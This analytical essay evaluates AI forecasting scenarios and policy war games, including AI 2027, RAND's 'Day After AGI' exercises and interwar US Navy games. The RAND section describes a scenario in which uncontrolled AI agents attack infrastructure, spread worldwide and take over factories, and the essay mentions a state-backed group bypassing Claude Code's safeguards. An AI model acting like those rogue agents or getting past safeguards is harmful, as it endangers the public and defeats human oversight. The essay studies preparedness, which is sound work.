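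Suppose all seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and the other eight run at half speed. The direct average is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73%. If the same predictions are grouped into five equally weighted categories, only one of them about computing power, the average is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%. The authors preferred categories because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable their AI would be. This is a reasonable choice, but someone who averaged the actual predictions directly could honestly report a pace of 84%.

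Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace may still have been faster than Lifland, one of its main authors, had thought likely. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027. If he expected one in 2030, then by a crude calculation he expected progress at less than half the scenario's speed.

As a baseline, respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, and it was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* therefore did no better than these informed respondents on the benchmark but much better on revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the following 18 months.

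### From 65% to five months ahead

The grades rose during 2026. In August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and used 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. Their worst remaining miss was on public attention to AI. They suspected they had measured it with a bad survey question, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader replied that people who work on AI meet an unusual number of others who talk about it, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impression.

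The authors' forecasts changed even more than the grades. In February the project calculated when the "takeoff", its name for the run from automated programming to superintelligence, would happen if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At the slower speed that becomes about 32 months, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported an even later forecast from the authors, who now expected superintelligence in 2034.

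In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than before. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length such an AI would need to handle from three years to one.

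The biggest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They all now thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute was more cautious and put the chance of a "fast year" driven by automated research by the end of 2027 at 26%.

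The estimate that reality is moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed is an average over many measures, while the five-month lead refers only to how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, that measure was among those behind schedule. It matters more than the others because the rest of the scenario depends on it, but it is also among the hardest to observe. METR said it would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold, and much of its evidence came from Anthropic, partly as staff estimates. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as in an earlier METR trial where experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower.

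*Checking in on AI-2027*, an online review from autumn 2025, graded that year more favorably, putting reality only about a month behind the scenario. A one-month lag after six months means progress at about 83% of the scenario's pace, so the review and the project's own figure of 65% are closer than they sound.

### Better on machines than on people

A multiplier such as 70% measures how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path, but it is little help when events take a different path. In AI 2027, China's government starts taking AI seriously in mid-2026, merges the country's leading AI projects and concentrates its computing power. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that this did not seem to have happened, although they had been about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind.

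Counting separate predictions handles such cases better but has its own problems. In April 2026 an independent tracker divided the scenario into 53 predictions and listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, a total of 27, or 51%. It listed four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Leaving out the last two groups raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Such a count also gives every prediction the same weight, including very safe ones. For instance, AI 2027 acknowledges that it was easy to predict that AI companies would have written rules for their models' behaviour, because they already had them.

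The person who maintains the tracker noticed that dangers were appearing before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws appeared roughly a year before the equivalent skill in the scenario.

On 9 December 2026, MIT Technology Review published its own check of AI 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine found the scenario largely correct on the leading companies' revenue, data-centre spending, AI's electricity use, and coding and hacking abilities. If anything, the revenue forecast was too low. The scenario put OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion, and Anthropic had nearly reached that by October. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario felt "roughly on track", with mathematics and other core abilities ahead of schedule.

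The predictions about society were less accurate. The stock market had not risen 30%, and there had been no protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that the promised productivity gains had not appeared either. He thought AI 2027 had been good at predicting the models and wrong about their effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have long argued that regulation and other bottlenecks will slow AI's effect on society. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, similarly said in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that armies and governments have developed over decades, and nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into them.

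The predicted protest is a rather harsh test, because a crowd of 8,000 would have failed it too. AI 2027 was right that there would be public opposition, though it took another form, as measures against data centres did well in the 2026 midterm elections. This is closer to a match of pressures than of events, and the match is weak because people can object to a data centre next door without worrying much about AI.

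The good marks for the scenario's forecasts of AI abilities are also open to dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models complete in real research work. At a success rate of 80%, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as the real ones at both companies. Anthropic has published less of this kind of data, so its models could be well ahead of those Naam examined. Even so, a model can be on schedule in tests with clear right answers and far behind in messy work, and the scenario's events in 2027 depend on the messy work.

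Much of what AI 2027 got right could be predicted from trends alone. Its weaker predictions are about people and institutions, which role-play might help with. This doesn't show that the games misled the authors, because nobody outside the project knows whether the stock market or the protest ever came up in play. But there is no sign yet that about 25 exercises helped the authors predict society as well as they predicted technology.

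### A five-year test: *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it alone during a weekend workshop, describing each of the next five years in turn. The period it covers is now almost over.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sorted Kokotajlo's predictions into hits and misses. Kokotajlo had predicted that programs that only continued a text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then act as agents, sometimes in teams. He expected companies to recoup the cost of $100 million training runs by 2023, and he came close on how much computing the largest run of 2024 would use. He also foresaw that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what they said.

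His misses were mostly about politics and culture. He expected a large surge of AI propaganda, censorship and personalized feeds that would sort people into bubbles. He also expected the internet to split along ideological lines, with separate versions for groups such as a Christian coalition. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he reviewed the essay and thought the propaganda had come, but on a smaller scale than he had feared, and that he was "probably just wrong" about AI changing people's political views.

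There is at least one exception to this pattern, because Kokotajlo also predicted sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips, a consequential political decision. Still, Nardo sees the same division in *AI 2027* and thinks it will matter more from now on, because politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI. The project's timeline forecasts don't cover this. Since August 2026 they have explicitly been forecasts of what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out the possibility that a government decides to slow it down, which the exercise allows.

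The essay deserves a lot of credit, because few people in 2021 expected anything like what it described. But it is only one essay, and people remember it partly because it did well. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time". Kokotajlo also wrote the essay alone, so its success is evidence for careful written forecasting and his skill at it, but not for role-play.

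### "A work of fiction"

Some critics reject the whole approach. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, reviewed the text before publication. Quoted in The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, he agreed that it raised some valid concerns but described it as "a work of fiction", arguing that expert contributions do not make a vivid story science.

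AI 2027 itself calls its task impossible, compares it with predicting the course of a third world war, and describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. It defends making concrete predictions because people can establish years later who was right, whereas forecasts about AI are usually too vague to check. Its authors offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who persuaded them to change their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. They also invited critics to bet against them.

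The authors have the stronger case for the period up to the end of 2026. Readers can check the invented company's revenue against that of real companies, and the authors have published results that embarrassed them. Marcus's description fits the later chapters much better. Readers can't infer the likelihood of either ending from an accurate revenue forecast, and a story with many steps can be persuasive even when each added step makes the whole less likely. The authors don't regard anything after April 2027 as a robust prediction, and players in their exercises act out the period the authors trust least.

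## RAND's exercises for a simulated US cabinet

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises stay closer to the present than the AI 2027 exercise, in which players act out the months before superintelligence. RAND normally sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that, apart from the crisis in the briefing, politics and technology are much as they are today. It therefore soon becomes clear whether anything like the crisis happens.

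### Two hours on the Principals Committee

The players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which the heads of departments such as State, Defense and the Treasury agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Smith and colleagues ask for only "light roleplay", so whoever plays the Treasury secretary should look after the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real secretary. Nobody has to prepare, so a game takes only two hours of an official's time, and RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups.

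Each scenario is both a crisis that the United States has to deal with at once and a sign that AGI may be coming. The designers combined the two because they doubt that the government will settle most questions about AGI in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents, and they want to learn beforehand what officials will wish they had ready. During the game, a notetaker records the judgements the players' advice depends on, the capabilities they ask for, and the response plans ("playbooks") they wish somebody had written. In some games, the players also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

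In autumn 2025 Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run averaged about 27 player hours, the equivalent of 13 people playing for two hours.

Girven's stated goal of preparedness rather than prediction suits RAND's games better than it would suit most AI games, because RAND designed its games to produce lists of missing capabilities and plans. The goal also affected the choice of crises. Smith and colleagues built one scenario around loss of control over AI because the damage could be very large, though they conceded that nobody knows how it would happen. That is a normal way to choose what to rehearse, but it would produce bad forecasts.

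### Five crises

RAND Europe has adapted the format for other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The table lists the scenario from these games under the name of the fictional AI model at its centre.

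| Scenario | Report published | What the players faced |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | October 2025 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; a US company then says it has AGI and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | October 2025 | A deadly cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| Cyber Surprise | March 2026 | China gains an advantage in AI hacking |
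| Viral Uplift | April 2026 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | July 2026 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; a rival model with few safeguards then becomes available to anyone |

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. Players had to judge whether the American company had really reached AGI and whether China could do so in a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that much of the advice also depended on whether players thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted aggressive action, which meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American work, and players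 often suggested more investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to classified data. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, opens with an attack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Players considered it an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks fast. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, players wanted a much quicker way to identify an attacker.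 They also leaned towards harsher measures because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. They considered shutting down the machines most at risk, but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the companies that own them.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

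Viral Uplift had ten runs and 119 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. No AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic, so only the older pandemic exercises can be compared with real events.

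The three European games each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members. In the first turn, they could pressure FlowGPT's developer, which their government had funded. Pressure no longer helped in the second turn, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Shamir and colleagues report that players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. Players also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

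### How much came from the briefings

Many of these findings follow closely from what the designers wrote. They hid the attacker's identity in Robot Insurgency, and the players concluded that identifying attackers was a priority. They had a company claim to have AGI, and the players wanted a way to check such claims. In Europe they made the state a backer of the dangerous model, and the players worried about the embarrassment of turning on a company it had backed. These reactions are sensible, but a thoughtful person reading the briefing alone could have had them. The players added more when they worked out that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible, and when the prospect of a second attack made them more aggressive.

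The mix of players also limits what the games can show about a real cabinet. Smith and colleagues' figures for Robot Insurgency add up to 50 people, 17 of whom were current or former government officials. Eleven of these officials played in the fourth game, while the third game had one official and 11 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts may well understand AI better than a cabinet does, but that makes their choices weak evidence of what a cabinet would choose. RAND invited some of the officials because they had shown an interest in AI, so those officials may have taken the scenario more seriously than their colleagues would.

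Smith and colleagues mostly describe the players' views with phrases such as "many participants", so it is hard to tell how many groups would have advised, say, a military response. They also changed the scenario and the suggested courses of action between games. They plan to look for trends once they have run enough games. For now, their report on Robot Insurgency is more useful for learning what people discussed than for predicting what a committee would decide.

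The crisis in Robot Insurgency takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing like it happened then. This doesn't count for much against the exercise, since its designers had not called the crisis likely. RAND had a separate project for questions of likelihood. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, and the question closed on schedule. Unlike an exercise on the same subject, the project produced forecasts that anyone can score against the answer.

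### Cyber Surprise and Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber Surprise can be compared more closely with real events, because an important development in AI and cybersecurity followed it. On 7 April 2026, a few weeks after RAND published its report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND's designers had chosen the subject months earlier, since Girven was already listing Cyber Surprise among RAND's scenarios in autumn 2025.

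In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. *AI 2027* had predicted comparable hacking skill about a year later.

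The United States did get a surprise about AI hacking, but it came from an American company. In RAND's exercises the president decides after the committee gives its advice, but in April Anthropic made the first decisions. It held back the model from general release and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic called the effort Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

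Anthropic disclosed a good deal about the model's abilities but much less about the flaws. It described some that developers had already repaired. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details now. It also promised a public report within 90 days. A US government that learned of a Chinese advantage through spying would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, because an announcement could expose its source. Anthropic had a reason to go public, because it needed dozens of organisations to start repairs and could not easily have kept that secret.

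It is less clear what allied governments heard. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, but its announcement mentions discussions only with US officials, and all 11 named partners are American. People in allied countries use the same browsers and operating systems, so they benefited from the repairs even if nobody had briefed their governments. But those governments would have needed access to the model to check their own systems with it.

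The US government's response is also hard to make out. Anthropic reported "ongoing discussions" with officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but did not say what the officials wanted. On 4 March, Anthropic had received the Pentagon's letter labelling it a supply-chain risk. Two days later, the White House had published a cyber strategy that promised to adopt AI agents for both "network defense and disruption", as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes. One part of the government was promoting AI agents for cyber operations while another was trying to get rid of the company that was about to announce the most capable hacking model. A group of cabinet members sharing one briefing is a poor model of such a divided government.

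The exercise's premise may still come true. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes from most assessments that China already has comparable models or will have them in just under a year. Chinese hackers have also gained an advantage from AI built in America. According to Just Security, Anthropic judged in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

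Even if China catches up, American companies will have had the capability first. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models, at three levels of access, to security professionals who meet its conditions. American defenders will therefore have had a head start, whereas in Cyber Surprise China has the advantage. Advice from that game on how to confront China would not have helped officials decide what to do about an American company that had already acted.

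Two Moonshots came closer in one respect, although it isn't about hacking. In its second turn, an American company reports a breakthrough to the US government, which has to decide how to work with the company. But the fictional company asks for direct support, while Anthropic organised and paid for much of the response itself.

RAND could easily get too much credit for that resemblance, because it had nine scenarios by autumn 2025. If each had an independent 20% chance (an invented figure) of resembling some important event in the following year, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. A large collection of scenarios will nearly always contain something that looks prophetic later. That isn't a reason to avoid a large collection for training, but a match is weaker evidence of foresight when someone picks the scenario after the event.

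### The NSA and research on breaking codes

The events of late 2026 were more like a committee crisis. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used online, and both companies told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google had also reported progress, though less of it. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

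The government's side of the talks included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems. In early December the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the request as stopping the work and leaving anything further to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA then disputed the accounts of a pause, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The reports rest on unnamed sources, so the request is likely but not certain.

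The public had first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, in two notices. One, from three federal bodies including the NSA, said that discoveries by American companies affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the NSA alone, called them "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out. The conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described how officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm the public.

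In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and acknowledged "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They did not announce a pause or name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they would not publish their methods. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. This newer encryption is meant to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect it. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

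Allied governments could read the notices of 2 December like everyone else. It does not appear to be public whether Washington had told any of them during the summer. An early private warning would have given them several more months to replace their encryption, which takes years.

### Dilemmas that carried over

The choice between slowing down and staying ahead appears in both Two Moonshots and the NSA's reported request, but the reasons differ. In the exercise, players who worried most about China tended to favour speed, while those who worried about the dangers of AI were more willing to slow down. The officials in VandeHei's account worried that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, so for them competition with China was a reason to pause. The players' dilemma did arise in reality, but anyone who had used the exercise to predict which side the China hawks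 would take might have picked the wrong one.

The December notices also fit a finding from Europe that Shamir and colleagues reported in July: players preferred specific, practical information for the people most at risk to broad warnings or silence. The US government had kept quiet for months and then issued a broad warning that conflicted with its own joint notice, though the NSA also published specific steps for organisations to take. This seems the best match of any published finding from these exercises, because it concerns the players' preferences and came out five months before the event. Even so, most experts in crisis communication could have given the same advice without a game.

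Players in Two Moonshots and in Europe worried that governments could not check what AI companies told them. The exercises were right about this general weakness, but it probably mattered less in December because the companies' discovery concerned encryption, the government's strongest field. The NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If the discovery had been about, say, an AI that manipulates people, the government might have depended on the companies' word much as the players did.

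Identifying the attacker, which was so important in Robot Insurgency, also came up in the Claude Code case. Players had suggested that the government might need AI companies' help to identify attackers, because most AI experts work in the private sector. Three weeks after RAND published that report, Anthropic identified the group that had misused its tool. But the players' expectation was a safe one, because private security companies had been tracing attacks to foreign governments for more than a decade.

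RAND's players have much less time than the NSA and the companies had. They get a briefing, argue for less than an hour and advise the president, and in Robot Insurgency their second meeting comes a week later. The NSA and the companies had months to check the mathematics, prepare guidance and argue over wording in private, and they still published conflicting notices. A short game can show what people overlook in a hurry, but it leaves out problems that build up when a few agencies and companies keep a secret for a long time.

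RAND chose crises because Smith and colleagues expected the government to make AI policy mostly by responding to incidents. The discoveries were an incident of sorts, but the government acted before anyone had suffered harm. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the United States already had something like secret advance regulation. A game that starts with a cabinet hearing the news for the first time would leave out that earlier oversight.

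### Have officials used the lessons?

No official appears to have said publicly that a lesson from a Day After AGI exercise changed a decision, a plan or a budget. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes the games as preparation for policymakers and others, but doesn't name anyone who put a lesson into practice. Players in Robot Insurgency recommended steps that cybersecurity experts would recommend anyway, such as better analysis of AI-enabled attacks and stronger protection for infrastructure. If the government takes these steps, that alone won't show that the game was the reason.

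The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the games had no effect. Serving officials from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce and Defense and from the intelligence agencies took part in Robot Insurgency, and they may have remembered something useful when the companies called about encryption. The government kept that episode secret for months, and it would be unlikely to have publicised meetings at which someone mentioned a RAND game. RAND's researchers also make their case to officials directly. A speaker in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* urged the government to prepare for contingencies such as losing control of an AI. Officials could learn the games' lessons this way, but that is not evidence that they acted on them.

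Other organisers have recruited people with the power to act. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two US House committees played the US government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Members of Congress can turn lessons from the game into law, although playing it doesn't commit them to anything.

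A US Army exercise comes closer to showing direct use of the results. Fourteen technology executives suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict, and military officers and officials questioned them. According to Breaking Defense, the Army then planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units. It had already set aside money for rapid purchases. RAND started its exercises on its own initiative and paid for them from its own income and donations, so no agency had set aside money to act on the results.

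## US Navy games before the Pacific war

RAND has to persuade officials to act on its findings. The US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, could influence the navy more directly because until 1934 it belonged to the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer. Between 1919 and 1941 its students, who were serving officers, spent most of their course playing war games, usually against Japan. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that these games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning a navy built around battleships into the one that won the Pacific war.

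People who cite this case usually quote Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. *Planning for the Kamikazes* (Hanley, 2017) reproduces what he said at the Naval War College on 10 October 1960. Nimitz said that officers there had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze tactics, the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots towards its end. In a looser version, given by the historian Craig Symonds in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz diary unveils naval war college legacy of learning*, Nimitz claimed that the games anticipated every event "at some level" apart from the kamikaze, which is almost impossible to disprove. The original quotation also deserves some caution, because Nimitz was a guest at the college where he had studied and was speaking 15 years after the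 war.

### How the officers played

Vlahos (1980) reports in *The Blue Sword* that the class of 1932 spent 304 of 326 days on games. In a strategic game, two staffs separated by screens plotted their fleets' movements on tracing paper, while umpires kept a master plot that showed both sides. When the fleets met, the officers could fight the battle on a tiled floor with lead ships less than an inch long. Each move represented three minutes at sea and could take an hour to play.

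Adjudication took up much of that hour. To work out the damage from battleship gunfire in one move, officers made 45 calculations using 15 penalty tables and 200 pages of gunnery data, allowing for factors such as range, smoke, glare and the damage a ship had already suffered. They measured a ship's toughness by the number of hits from 14-inch shells it could take before it sank, which was 15 to 20 for a battleship, three to five for a cruiser and about one for a destroyer.

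Vlahos found records of 318 games. Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 strategic games. In the 106 purely tactical games, the Americans fought Britain 52 times and Japan 49 times. The officers expected a war with Japan, but the Royal Navy was the strongest opponent they could practise against.

The staff kept revising the rules as technology changed and exercises at sea supplied new data. At their longest, the rules ran to 160 pages, with a quarter of the space on aircraft and less than a tenth on gunfire. Some rules deliberately made aircraft better than existing ones, so that players could see what might be possible a few years later.

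Detailed rules could also be wrong or manipulated. Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used game results to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a bad deal for the United States. In the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman says Sims cheated by crediting British guns with far better performance than they had. With the correct figures, the American fleet did better than the British one.

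### From a dash to Manila to a slow advance

In the 1920s the American war plan was to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, then an American possession. Planners called this the "through ticket to Manila". In successive games, the fleet tended to arrive in worse condition. At the end of the crossing, it had 15 large warships still active in a 1923 game and ten battleships afloat in a 1928 game. In a 1933 game, only seven battleships were undamaged after two massive Japanese torpedo attacks at night. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the trend worried the players, and many said afterwards that the direct crossing could not be done.

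The Naval War College's record of the 1933 game covers 44 moves and includes notes by six officers and an analysis by Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who headed the college's new research department. By Friedman's account, Van Auken pointed out that most of the American battleships had underwater damage and would have nowhere to repair it, while the Japanese could repair their ships in dockyards at home. The Chief of Naval Operations read the analysis and changed the plan to a step-by-step advance, in which the fleet would seize and build bases on the way.

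This is about as direct an effect on policy as any war game has had. But the idea was not new. *War Plan Orange* (1991), Edward Miller's history of the plan named after the navy's code word for Japan, describes a decades-long dispute between supporters of a quick thrust and supporters of a gradual advance. Friedman also mentions an army officer's comment that the army had known the dash would fail and that the navy had been fooling itself for years. The game's contribution was to make naval officers work through the consequences themselves, in enough detail that they could no longer ignore the missing dry docks.

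The change rested on more than one game. Van Auken's report drew on all the games against Japan between 1927 and 1933, according to Logel's (2016) review of *Playing War*. The next class's fleets began in more or less the condition in which the 1933 advance had left them, according to *Analyses and comment upon Operation Problem III and Tactical Problem III* (Van Auken, 1934).

By 1935 the American players were moving through the Japanese-held islands and building a base at Truk. In 1938 they planned to take Eniwetok, Ponape and Truk in turn, and in a later game that year they continued to Yap and Peleliu. The 1939 game began in the third year of an imagined war, with more than three million Americans in the armed forces.

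### Testing Nimitz's claim

Wayne Hughes, a retired navy captain whom Hanley consulted, called Nimitz's "absolutely nothing" claim grossly inaccurate and listed several things the games had not predicted. The table combines his list with the findings of Vlahos and Friedman.

| What happened in the war | Was it in the games? | According to |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans advance from island to island across the central Pacific | Yes, by 1935 | Vlahos |
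| Japan makes risky torpedo attacks at night | Yes | Friedman |
| Aircraft losses are very heavy | Yes | Friedman |
| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | Not in any surviving game | Friedman |
| American submarines wage a large campaign against Japanese shipping | Only on a small scale | Friedman |
| Radar helps fighters defend carriers | No | Friedman |
| Carriers replace battleships as the core of the fleet | No | Hughes, in Hanley |
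| The Americans fight in the Solomons and make a second advance through New Guinea | No | Hughes, in Hanley |
| The United States prepares to invade Japan | No | Vlahos |

Pearl Harbor is the hardest of these to reconcile with Nimitz's remark. Players did consider surprise attacks, and in one game Japanese submarines struck the American battle fleet in California. But the college taught officers to weigh possible gains against probable losses, and under its rules an alerted defence might have sunk several of the attacking carriers, so a sensible student playing Japan would have avoided such an attack. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the real one, was willing to lose carriers if he could destroy at least four battleships. Avin and colleagues told their players to make about one action in ten something unlikely, which partly corrects for this kind of caution.

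Nimitz's remark also leaves out events that happened in the games but not in the war. For two decades, officers rehearsed a decisive battle between lines of battleships, which Vlahos notes was the one major part of the games missing from the Pacific campaign. Someone who had treated the games as a forecast would have been right about the campaign's route but wrong to expect a decisive battleship battle. Hanley's milder claim, that the games helped Nimitz understand developments as they happened and adjust his strategy, is easier to defend.

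### Ships, formations and pilots

The games also affected how the navy built and used its ships. They showed that carriers' flight decks would often be disabled, so the navy looked for decks that crews could repair quickly at sea. Friedman thinks that without such decks the United States would have had no working carriers in the Pacific at vital moments in 1942 and 1943. Japanese carriers lacked them, and *Shōkaku*, one of Japan's two best, missed the Battle of Midway in June 1942 because it had been damaged in the Coral Sea a month earlier. Heavy aircraft losses in the games also led the navy to prepare to train pilots in large numbers, which Japan did not do.

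Other ideas came from individual students. Joseph Reeves encountered a problem with operating aircraft in the games, and his solution let three American carriers operate as many aircraft at Midway as four Japanese ones. Roscoe MacFall devised the circular formation that protected American fleets during the war. Nimitz had seen it used in the games and persuaded the navy to adopt it.

These are better evidence than Nimitz's remark because each links something in a game to something the navy later did, but they don't show that the games won the war. By 1944 American shipyards and aircraft factories were outproducing Japan's by a wide margin, and the navy would probably have won with worse preparation. By the start of the war, 99% of the navy's admirals had graduated from the college, so nobody can compare them with a group of American admirals who hadn't played the games. The best comparison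 is with Britain. Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, says that students at the Royal Naval College in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and he considers the Royal Navy's wartime record in the air generally undistinguished. But Britain was also fighting a different war, against different enemies.

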